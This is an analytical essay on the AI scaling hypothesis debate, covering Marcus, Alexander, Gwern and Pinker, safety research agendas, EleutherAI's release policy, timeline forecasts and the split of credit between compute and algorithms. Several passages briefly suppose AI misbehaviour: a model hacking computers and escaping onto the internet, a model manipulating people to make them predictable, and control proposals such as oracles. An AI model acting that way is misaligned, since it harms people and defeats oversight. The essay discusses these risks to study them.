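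Davis and Marcus's comparison is too small to show much, however. With 157 tests in one year and 80 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so their 5-point rise is consistent with either no improvement or a 15-point gain. They also marked strictly. When GPT-3 suggested that a diner without a soup spoon ask the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork, they counted the answer as a failure because of the fork. They acknowledged that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers.

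GPT-4's perfect score has a different weakness. The prompts were all over the internet by 2023, and OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on them. One commenter reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the web pages with the prompts mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which would not obviously teach a model the right ones. These replies make memorization less likely, but famous prompts are a poor test of any later model, so these fifteen can no longer show which side is right.

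### Single examples and whole classes of problem

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the examples had never been his goalposts. He and Davis cared about kinds of failure: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and lapsing into irrelevance. They had set out these goals in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. He accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given prompt correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change" because they still had no internal model of the world.

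This defense is coherent, and it explains the pattern Alexander noticed. If a critic's real target is a class of problems, finding a new example after the old one is fixed does not move the goalposts.

This is hard to test. Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis could still find "lots of examples" of failures. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The bet specified no failure rate, and even a model that makes one mistake in ten thousand answers will produce lots of examples for someone who looks hard enough. A commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a better test, which was to build a benchmark from a class of problems that supposedly stays hard and see whether models keep failing it. Using new questions from the same class would also prevent models from relying on memorized answers.

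Another commenter defended open-ended criticism, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of the flexible intelligence people have, so critics can fairly say "it's not AGI yet" as long as they keep finding important abilities that models lack. That is a good answer to someone who claims the current model is AGI, but it doesn't show that a larger model couldn't be.

This was also Alexander's main point in his reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 more than a hundred billion. Alexander's estimate for a human brain, which he called "irresponsible", is 100 trillion. If a model a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons badly, and a model a hundred times smaller than that reasons worse, that is weak evidence that a brain-sized model would fail. He also asked a five-year-old the questions, and she got 73% right, compared with 63% for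 GPT-3. Alexander doubted that she had no model of the world at all, and thought that people develop such models gradually from simpler pattern matching.

Marcus objected to Alexander's account of his position. He wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never claimed to have proved that scaling would fail, only that there was evidence against it. The current text of Alexander's essay has "provide evidence" where Marcus quoted it as "prove". Marcus also cited BIG-Bench, a collection of tests with 442 authors. Its paper concludes that some limitations "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

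Part of Alexander's essay helps the skeptics. He recalls that in 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer writing poetry. Deep Blue then beat the world champion but couldn't play checkers. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess required, so he had good reason to stop treating it as a sign of general intelligence. Reassessing a test like this looks the same as moving a goalpost. The blog post *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* nevertheless accuses Marcus and other critics of simply shifting the definition of "intelligent" to dismiss systems that would have been impossible a few years earlier.

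### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker joined the argument in 2022 and separated two questions that both sides had been mixing. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and the engineering question is whether making such models larger will produce better AI. Just as an airplane can outperform a bird without explaining how birds fly, larger models could produce better AI without explaining how people think and speak.

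Pinker saw Marcus and Davis's prompts as experiments on the scientific question. Scientists design more sensitive tests as they learn more, rather than choosing one decisive test in advance. He also had evidence unrelated to trick prompts. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training text, which he estimated to equal about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years.

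That answers the goalpost charge if the question is about human psychology, but Gwern and Alexander were arguing about engineering, and so was Marcus when he wrote that it was time to invest in different approaches. For engineering, it matters a great deal whether the next model solves the problem, whatever method it uses.

Pinker also thought that the engineering question was badly posed. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in a particular environment, so there would be as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected gadgets to keep improving without leading to a single general intelligence. He doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, and GPT-4 soon proved him wrong on the fifteen prompts. But he admitted that GPT-3 had already refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, so he too made one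 of the admissions that Gwern said were so rare.

### Asking the proponents for predictions

Gwern's challenge is just as awkward for his own side. In his essay, he asks whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and answers "Not that I know of". He gives the same answer when he asks whether anyone knows what a larger model would learn.

His one specific guess, made after looking at the graphs, was that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a much larger collection of Winograd-style puzzles, would "fall" by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. The guess is hard to check because he didn't say what score would count as falling, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.

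Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong hypothesis unfalsifiable because it lacks specific predictions. To fix this, they propose preregistration, a common practice in the social sciences in which researchers publish their predictions and scoring methods before running the experiment.

Intelligence tests work on people because people who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on others, so a few questions can indicate general ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody has shown this to be true of language models. If they are right, a high IQ score is weak evidence of a model's general ability. Marcus's evidence has the same limitation, because a model that miscounts trophies may still be good at other things.

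Supporters of scaling have two good replies. One is that a theory can be tested on averages even if it doesn't predict particular cases. Lukas Finnveden's projections of average benchmark scores could have turned out wrong, but they held up fairly well for PaLM and GPT-4. This supports the claim that scale brings steady improvement, though it doesn't show that the improvement leads to general intelligence.

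The other reply is that the experts' claims were more confident than Gwern's. An expert who says that AGI is almost certainly decades away needs some account of what larger models will be unable to do. Gwern could admit that he had no such account and still object to the experts' confidence. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Earlier flights had survived unexpected damage, and some took this as evidence of safety, but Feynman saw it as a warning because nobody fully understood the damage. Gwern argued similarly that people who couldn't explain why GPT-3 was so good couldn't rule out that its successors would be much better. This is a strong argument for taking the scaling hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is probable, because it is an argument from ignorance.

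#### Whether "scale" changed its meaning

Proponents can also move the goalposts, by broadening what counts as scaling. In 2022 Alexander imagined a future image generator that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". Since then developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. Supporters often count this as scaling too, but if any use of more computing power counts, almost any progress will confirm the hypothesis.

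This criticism applies less to Gwern than to most, because the GPT-3 successor he imagined in his essay already combined text with video, robotics and reinforcement learning. A note dated October 2025 gives "Roughly, yes" as the answer to whether developers are now discussing such systems. He also estimated that a game-playing program like AlphaGo could become much stronger if it used its training hardware to search ahead during play, an early example of using more computation when a program runs. The criticism applies better to people who argued in 2022 that size alone would fix the mistakes, though that doesn't settle how much of the later progress came from size.

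### The bets, and what Marcus says now

By the end of their exchange, Alexander and Marcus had put numbers on their views, as Gwern asked. Alexander gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would also not require a major shift toward the "neurosymbolic" systems Marcus favors, which combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift at all, beyond basics such as sensors and a longer memory for text.

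Marcus, who had been accused of moving the goalposts, put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%. His critic Alexander put it at 60%, so both thought scaling alone would probably fall short. Marcus put the chance that symbols will be part of the shift at 80%, and he accepted Alexander's last two predictions as bets.

Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole movies, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. This is a real commitment, but current models can't meet its condition however well they perform, because developers have changed much more than their size.

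The bets have a similar ambiguity. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a symbolic memory. Many models now write and run programs or call a calculator. In August 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 with two such tools, the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha and a code interpreter. A supporter of scaling can call this a language model using software as a person would, while Marcus can call it a hybrid. Neither bet can be settled until most people agree that AGI exists, and people may still disagree then about whether such a system is a hybrid.

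Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked together on the test, although they had taken opposite sides in the debate. For each problem, they published the correct solution, both systems' answers and a comment explaining the mark, so readers who disagree with a mark can assign their own.

Benjamin Todd repeated the accusation in February 2025 in a LessWrong post called *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, which traced Marcus's successive lists of AI failures. Marcus has asked his critics which specific claim of his was wrong. He now says his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or reasoning, and that this still seems true. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow,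 deliberate thinking, and said that combining them would be better than current AI but still not sufficient.

Marcus's claim about training data is compatible with the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026, since the models behind them had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. But his 2020 examples were about counting trophies and cookies, while the targets in his later bet about what AI will achieve by the end of 2027 include a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. Marcus can rightly say that his general criterion has stayed the same since 2019, but the examples have become much harder, as Alexander can point out.

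Alexander also opened a prediction market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* One participant wrote that OpenAI's o3 and its rivals were impressive and useful "but still very easy to trip up". Another was unsure how the question would resolve even if the deadline were today.

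## What the claim changed in AI safety work

Marcus and Alexander argued about whether larger networks would ever be intelligent. People who already feared AGI asked what to do if the answer was yes. If AGI requires no new insight, it could arrive as soon as somebody pays for a large enough network. Whoever spends the most would probably build it first. It would also resemble the language models of 2020, so safety researchers could start by studying those.

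People could believe in scaling without believing that AGI was close. Ethan Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal AI institute Mila, was known for publicizing a sweatshirt that read "scale is all you need". Yet in a 2022 interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he put his median date for AGI at 2040 and gave only a 10% chance that it would arrive by about 2035. He thought the winner would be whoever had "the best funding model for supercomputers" and was willing to spend all the money on one training run. Jared Kaplan had told him that Google and Amazon had at least 10 times the compute of OpenAI or Anthropic but divided it among many teams. Caballero imagined a Chinese institute spending $40 billion to train a model on all of YouTube, and Kaplan then taking his straight-line scaling plots to the White House to ask for the same amount.

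### What safety researchers should study

Andy Jones applied the argument to safety research within about two months of the GPT-3 paper. In the comments on *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, he wrote that a lot of safety work looked as if it would "make a hypothetical kind of AI safe" rather than the ordinary kind companies were building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded, was known for mathematical work on idealized agents. Jones understood that people had done such work because they were worried about the worst case, in which a self-improving program emerges from something that looks harmless.

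His readers were less sure that everyone should switch. One imagined a small organization that in 2010 had tried to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. (To align an AI is to make it pursue what people want.) Its early results might have attracted money and talent, which it could have moved to deep learning later. Or it might have looked ridiculous by 2015, when the field had abandoned the designs it was studying. Another reader gave several reasons for staying with more abstract work:

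- A researcher might think that nobody could make AGI built with current methods safe, and so prepare for the case where AGI takes much longer.
- Changing fields could make someone only 60% as productive for a long time.
- Current methods might not lead to AGI.
- There were few projects ready for newcomers to join.

In the 2021 LessWrong post *How would the scaling hypothesis change things*, a user asked what people would do differently if the hypothesis were true. One commenter, who expected human-level AGI between 2045 and 2060, said they would move that estimate 10 to 20 years earlier and change their research, since deep learning had already made most of classic computer vision obsolete. But they would hardly change their low estimate of the risk to humanity, and they welcomed faster progress because it would end scarcity sooner. They also doubted the hypothesis and expected returns to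 diminish soon. Their reply shows that whether readers saw a shorter timeline as more dangerous depended on what they already believed about AGI.

Another respondent already accepted the hypothesis but thought nobody would get to test it, because people who kept improving algorithms would build transformative AI first. This person worried more about a stronger version, in which existing designs would learn efficiently from limited data if they were simply made enormous. In that case a big enough project could already transform the world, and policy would become urgent at once. The respondent gave addition as an example. On the weaker view, GPT-4 would carry digits better but still make mistakes on long sums, whereas on the stronger view GPT-5 might add 15-digit numbers flawlessly even if its developers had removed every sum of ten or more digits from its training text.

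#### Gao's proposals

Leo Gao, a co-founder of the research collective EleutherAI, worked out a research program in a June 2021 essay. He thanked Gwern for comments and cited *The Scaling Hypothesis* for the idea that models learn common, simple patterns before rare, complicated ones.

Gao asked what a model must represent internally to predict text. A model trained on Wikipedia could learn only the correlations between words, but it could also represent the people who write the articles, or even simulate every particle on Earth. Correlations are the easiest to learn. If developers add tweets, which have little in common with encyclopedia articles, a model that learned only correlations must learn a second set almost from scratch, while one that represents people needs only small changes. With enough variety in the data, representing people becomes easier. This matters for safety because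 researchers can only use a model's concept of human values if it has one. Gao said the argument was mostly intuition, with little experimental evidence yet.

Gao then considered two ways the scaling curve might end. The loss might level off before models learned to reason, in which case they would never be dangerous and nobody would need to align them. Or it might keep falling until only the true randomness of text remained. He thought the second outcome would come with very little warning. Memorizing the names of towns lowers the loss more than reasoning does, so models might improve at logic slowly through several orders of magnitude of scale, then quickly once they had run out of easier things to learn, without any unusual change in the loss curve.

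Gao's proposals all use a large language model as raw material:

| Proposal | How it would work | Gao's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a reward model | Find the model's own representation of human values and train another system to pursue it | About a 10% chance of working, but worth more research |
| Emulate people | Have the model act as a brilliant scientist, or a team of them, at great speed | Roughly as safe as the people it imitates |
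| Amplify human judgment | Use the model to imitate people, or to debate, in schemes that rely on human supervision | Cautiously optimistic |
| Build an oracle | Have the model only answer questions, perhaps only scientific ones | The most likely outcome by default, and probably safe enough for weaker systems |

He did not expect any of the proposals to control a very powerful AI, but he hoped to build a moderately safe system that could help people solve that harder problem. Because GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed, researchers could use them to begin work on each proposal, for example by looking for the parts of a network that represent a simple concept.

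#### Whether the data matters more than the goal

Rohin Shah drew a narrower lesson in the Alignment Newsletter. Safety researchers had often tried to predict an AI's behavior from the reward it was trained to maximize. Shah argued that if scaling works, the training objective matters much less than the data. Choosing an objective such as "predict the next word" takes perhaps tens of bits of information, whereas the training text contributes millions. Developers could have picked a different objective, such as filling in missing words, and ended up with much the same model. So it would be a mistake to assume that a future GPT would do whatever improved its predictions, such as manipulating people to make them more predictable.

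One commenter objected that counting bits doesn't show that all objectives are equally safe, because some might make safe behavior much easier to obtain. Shah still believed his conclusion but agreed that his argument had not established it. Another commenter thought the argument showed only that nobody knew what such a model would do, so the model might still turn against people. Shah considered this compatible with his argument, which removed one reason to expect a particular disaster but did not show that the model would be safe.

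A more basic objection was that safety research on language models would be of little use if advanced AI turned out to be built differently. A later critic compared it to aviation safety research by people who thought airships were the future, whose knowledge of hydrogen and helium would be of little use to someone designing an airplane. Five years after Gao's essay, the leading AI systems are still built on language models, so the researchers who followed this path have so far been studying the right kind of system.

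### EleutherAI's case for releasing a model

Researchers needed access to a large language model to study one, but OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface that hid its parameters. EleutherAI started in July 2020, when a group of volunteers set up a Discord chat server to build an open copy of GPT-3. The year before, one of its founders, Connor Leahy, had tried to recreate GPT-2 on his own, and people from MIRI had persuaded him not to release the result, arguing that it would set a bad precedent. After GPT-3, he came to favor releasing such models.

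EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* defends the release of such a model with arguments that rely heavily on scaling. Its members took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up transformer with no radically new ideas. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so they were confident that models of its size were not catastrophically dangerous. Researchers could therefore study such models before larger ones became dangerous, and some abilities worth studying, such as few-shot learning, were noticeable only in large models.

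EleutherAI also argued that secrecy had already failed. In its view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple the method was. If the scaling laws held, anyone with enough money could build a similar model, so EleutherAI thought withholding one would only hamper people with small budgets. OpenAI had estimated its own lead at about six months. On propaganda and spam, EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and said that society needed defenses against manipulation no matter who had the models.

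The 99% figure comes with no calculation, and the rule for when to stop is vague. EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the group did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models. The argument that release makes little difference also gets weaker as more people act on it. Rethink Priorities later listed free software among the things that sped up the development of models like GPT-3.

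EleutherAI stayed well below its own limit. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in early 2022. Stella Biderman, its executive director, said in a statement to the US Senate that each was the largest open-source language model in the world when it came out. Leahy said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that the group's biggest influence would be giving academics access, so that not everything was "locked inside industry labs".

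Some participants joined for reasons other than AGI. By the group's own account, many came from outside machine learning and wanted a capable model that the public could use and scrutinize. Biderman told the Senate that the founders expected technologies like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and felt that keeping GPT-3 closed held back research on its abilities, limitations and biases.

### How much the essays changed people's plans

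The best evidence that Gwern's essay itself influenced someone is Jones's diary. His first entry about "AI anxiety" is dated June 3, 2020, six days after the GPT-3 paper appeared, and links to Gwern's May newsletter. But in 2021 he wrote that he was the only person he knew of who had "dropped everything" to work on AI safety after GPT-3, even in circles where he would have expected others to do the same.

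Shah, who had a wider view of the field, similarly wrote in the Alignment Newsletter in mid-2021 that the scaling hypothesis had affected AI safety mainly by making short timelines more fashionable. He thought it had not affected research much. He knew of three or four researchers who had changed what they worked on because of it, though he allowed that there might be others.

Some believers went into AI for other reasons. *Just Pivot to AI*, a post written after ChatGPT, called the scaling hypothesis a "Thielian secret" and treated it as a reason to move into AI. The phrase alludes to the investor Peter Thiel's term for an important truth that few people accept.

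#### Changes in timelines

Dated forecasts are better evidence than recollections, so the table shows the median years that two influential forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, gave for AGI or transformative AI. Kokotajlo's medians come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Cotra's come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that Scott Alexander started after Slate Star Codex.

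| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| Later in 2020 | 2030 | 2050s |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2040 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved 20 years closer in the year GPT-3 appeared, then barely changed. The figures are not strictly comparable, so the shift is not clear evidence of a strong reaction to GPT-3. He had first given a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and then a 40% chance, and the AI Futures Project later estimated medians from those probabilities. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI.

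Kokotajlo had another reason to change his mind. Cotra circulated her draft report on timelines that year, and he later recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. Gao said in a comment on Jones's post that he had skimmed the report and started from its aggressive forecast because it felt the most right to him. Shah thought Cotra's framework implicitly assumed the scaling hypothesis. People who had come to believe in scaling could therefore use her report to turn that belief into a date.

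#### New organizations

EleutherAI exists because of GPT-3, although its founders credit the model and not the essays about it. Anthropic is a poor example of the bloggers' influence, because OpenAI influenced the blogs, not the other way around. Dario Amodei and his co-founders from the GPT-3 team had bet on scaling before Gwern wrote about it.

Most other AI researchers were still unconvinced two years later. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern called scaling "still a minority paradigm" and wrote that the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it. On this evidence, GPT-3 did more than any essay to change people's plans, and the essays mattered mainly to a few readers who wanted to know what GPT-3 implied.

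### Readers who were less alarmed

Some people accepted that scaling would continue but didn't find GPT-3 shocking. In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds, or how abruptly AI will transform the world, with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps, while Christiano expected fast but fairly continuous growth.

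One reader of the debate plotted language models' results on Penn Treebank over time and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The reader suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern replied that OpenAI had only posted a paper and had not even tweeted it, and the reader withdrew the word "marketing".

Gwern's main objection was that the smooth curve measured the wrong thing. Nobody could use it to predict the loss at which a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, or even when it would solve a well-known benchmark. GPT-3 had shown that a small fall in loss could turn a toy into something useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that nobody could locate the end of the world on the curve either.

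Christiano answered that GPT-3 had mainly surprised people who had expected the trends to break, based on weak arguments. He offered to predict benchmark scores, revenue and the jobs that AI would do. The reader with the chart found it a little suspicious that the jumps always seemed to occur in things that are hard to measure, and invited Yudkowsky to name a jump in advance and bet on it.

Both sides could therefore cite GPT-3, since its loss was on trend and hardly anyone had predicted its abilities. The disagreement matters for safety work because it affects how much warning people should expect. If dangerous abilities grow as smoothly as benchmark scores, researchers can see them coming and test their methods on weaker models. If Gwern was right, a developer might train a dangerous model without seeing any change in the loss trend.

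Other people found it reassuring that language models learn by imitating human writing. Gao thought an AI that emulated people would be better aligned than many alternatives, but he did not think human values would stay safe if a powerful optimizer pursued them to extremes, because people have biases and can be corrupted. Jones wrote that in some ways the world was "kind of fortunate" that its fire alarm had turned out to be a language model, though this did not help him sleep. The argument from imitation is weaker for later models because developers also train them to get results through reinforcement learning, which can reward behavior that no person would have written down.

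### From scaling curves to AI that does AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for urgency in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, starts from a remark by Ilya Sutskever that models "just want to learn", and calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. On these estimates, the two together multiply effective compute by about ten a year, or 10,000 over the four years from GPT-4 to 2027. He also expected gains from what he called unhobbling, such as turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks.

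This scaling argument is broader than Gwern's, because only the growth in compute comes from larger training runs, while better algorithms and unhobbling require people to invent things. Aschenbrenner also compared GPT-2's ability to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high school student's, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

The second part depends on AI doing AI research. *Situational Awareness Summarized* explains that Aschenbrenner thought companies could speed up progress enormously by automating only the job of AI researcher. After a few more years of growth in computing capacity, they could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who might make five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year. Human researchers would need ten years to do the same at their rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

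#### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo had already written a well-known scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. He joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

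*AI 2027*'s forecasts also combine the two kinds of argument, which AXRP's podcast interview with its co-author, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), covers as separate topics. The forecast for superhuman coders relies on growth in effective compute and in time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. The forecast for later progress relies on those coders speeding up research. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027.

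In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to 75% in July. At 65%, the transition from coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, so progress would fall further behind unless AI took over some of the research. By then, the forecast's speed depended on AI doing research rather than on increased spending.

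By spring, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had begun to move earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new way to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They had been using time horizons, but nobody knew what length of task would count as full automation. They now favor uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI. They take the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, estimate how long it takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess is 0.5. After three doublings, the excess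 is 4, and engineers work five times as fast.

#### The update of November 2026

The largest change came on November 10, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, had given a superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

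Their main evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of test results. After October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

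METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the team's model.

METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the speed-up. This is the clearest difference from the arguments of 2020, when essayists expected faster progress because companies would buy more compute. But readers cannot check that conclusion, because the public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence. METR also described the 80% as a very uncertain guess.

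The new forecast does not depend on AI speeding up research any further. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, they still forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Their full model, which includes further acceleration, gave a median date of February 2027 when they required it to match METR's estimate for November 2026. When they also required it to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the median date moved later, because the speed-up then appeared to be growing more slowly.

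In 2020 and 2021, Jones and Gao advised researchers to study existing models while there was time. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher before they build one, so they instead call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

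## Whether scale alone was enough

The leading models of late 2026 can do far more than GPT-3, but they differ from it in much more than size, so their abilities do not by themselves show that scale was enough. Whether scale alone was enough also depends partly on what "alone" rules out.

Gwern's version of the hypothesis assumes a scalable architecture and leaves room for reinforcement learning, so it rules out less than people often assume. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he called GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete" and expected better ones. He described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning algorithms on top of large, simple networks. He also borrowed Yann LeCun's picture of AI as a cake, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labeled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

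This version would be less plausible if networks stopped improving well short of AGI, however much data and compute developers gave them, or if each new ability needed its own specially designed component, as DeepMind supposedly expected. A general training method that works better with more compute would not count against it.

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse (2023) calls a narrower version of the scaling hypothesis "scaling is all you need". It holds that people can reach AGI more or less by enlarging existing language models and training them for longer on more data. Read literally, it means that a much bigger GPT-3 would be enough. This version is easier to refute because it would be false if AGI required anything else.

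### What developers added after GPT-3

The 2022 Chinchilla rule, under which parameters and training text grow in equal proportion, counts as scaling because it corrected the earlier recipe for dividing compute between the two. Because of this rule, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that no dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token, would exceed PaLM's 540 billion parameters.

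Training on human feedback is an idea that GPT-3 did not use. People compare several of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. The method takes little compute compared with pretraining, and it gives the model a goal other than predicting text.

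One of Skalse's readers argued that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came from carefully chosen data, not from size. Skalse still classed ChatGPT with systems that are mostly big transformers with "comparably minor things added on top". The reader replied that these minor additions had evidently brought huge gains. A technically minor addition can still be essential, and if it is, the literal version of the hypothesis is false.

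In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a math or programming problem many times, and a program checks the results. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The method is partly a new idea, since it rewards the model for being right instead of for matching a text, and partly scaling, since developers can keep adding problems, attempts and compute.

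Reinforcement learning depends on earlier scaling, because a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of containing a correct one. If it succeeds once in 20 tries, the chance is 96%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which small models level off at much lower performance than large ones under this training, but adds that nobody has measured the relationship precisely.

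Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. This is scaling too, but the extra compute goes into each answer instead of into training. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts in which accuracy on competition math rose steadily with both training compute and the compute used to answer. Users could already ask older models to work step by step. The new idea was mainly in the training, which used reinforcement learning to make models much better at it.

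Tool use is the clearest example of improving a model's output without scaling. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. Another program runs the command and adds the result to the prompt. The model's parameters do not change, although a weak model would make poor use of the results.

This history fits Gwern's version much better than the literal one. Developers did more than build a bigger GPT-3, but they added general methods (human feedback, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning) to one large network rather than building separate modules for separate abilities. Gwern also expected some of these combinations. In 2022 he named math as a possible surprise, because language models could already write code and reason in text, and developers could combine them with systematic search and growing compute. But none of this shows that the additions were necessary.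 To find out, someone would have to train a plain text predictor with 2026 levels of compute and compare it with the real models.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Forecasters usually try to settle whether scale alone was enough by calculating how much improvement a scaling law predicts from the growth in compute and crediting the rest to better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth in training compute at about fivefold and annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for between 47% and 70% of that growth.

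The calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. It started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho's team credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain (range 3.3 to 45.7), about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

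Gundlach and colleagues first trained small networks with and without the field's later refinements, such as newer optimizers. The refinements they tested, together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a gain of only a factor of 7.9. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type. The transformer's curve was steeper, so an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match it at a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much at a lower loss. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gave a gap of about 77 times. Forethought, apparently using an earlier version of the paper, gives these three figures as 6, 28 and 91.

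For 2023, the team combined these projections with estimates from other research:

| Change | Projected gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) | Larger at greater scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% | Yes |
| From Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% | Yes |
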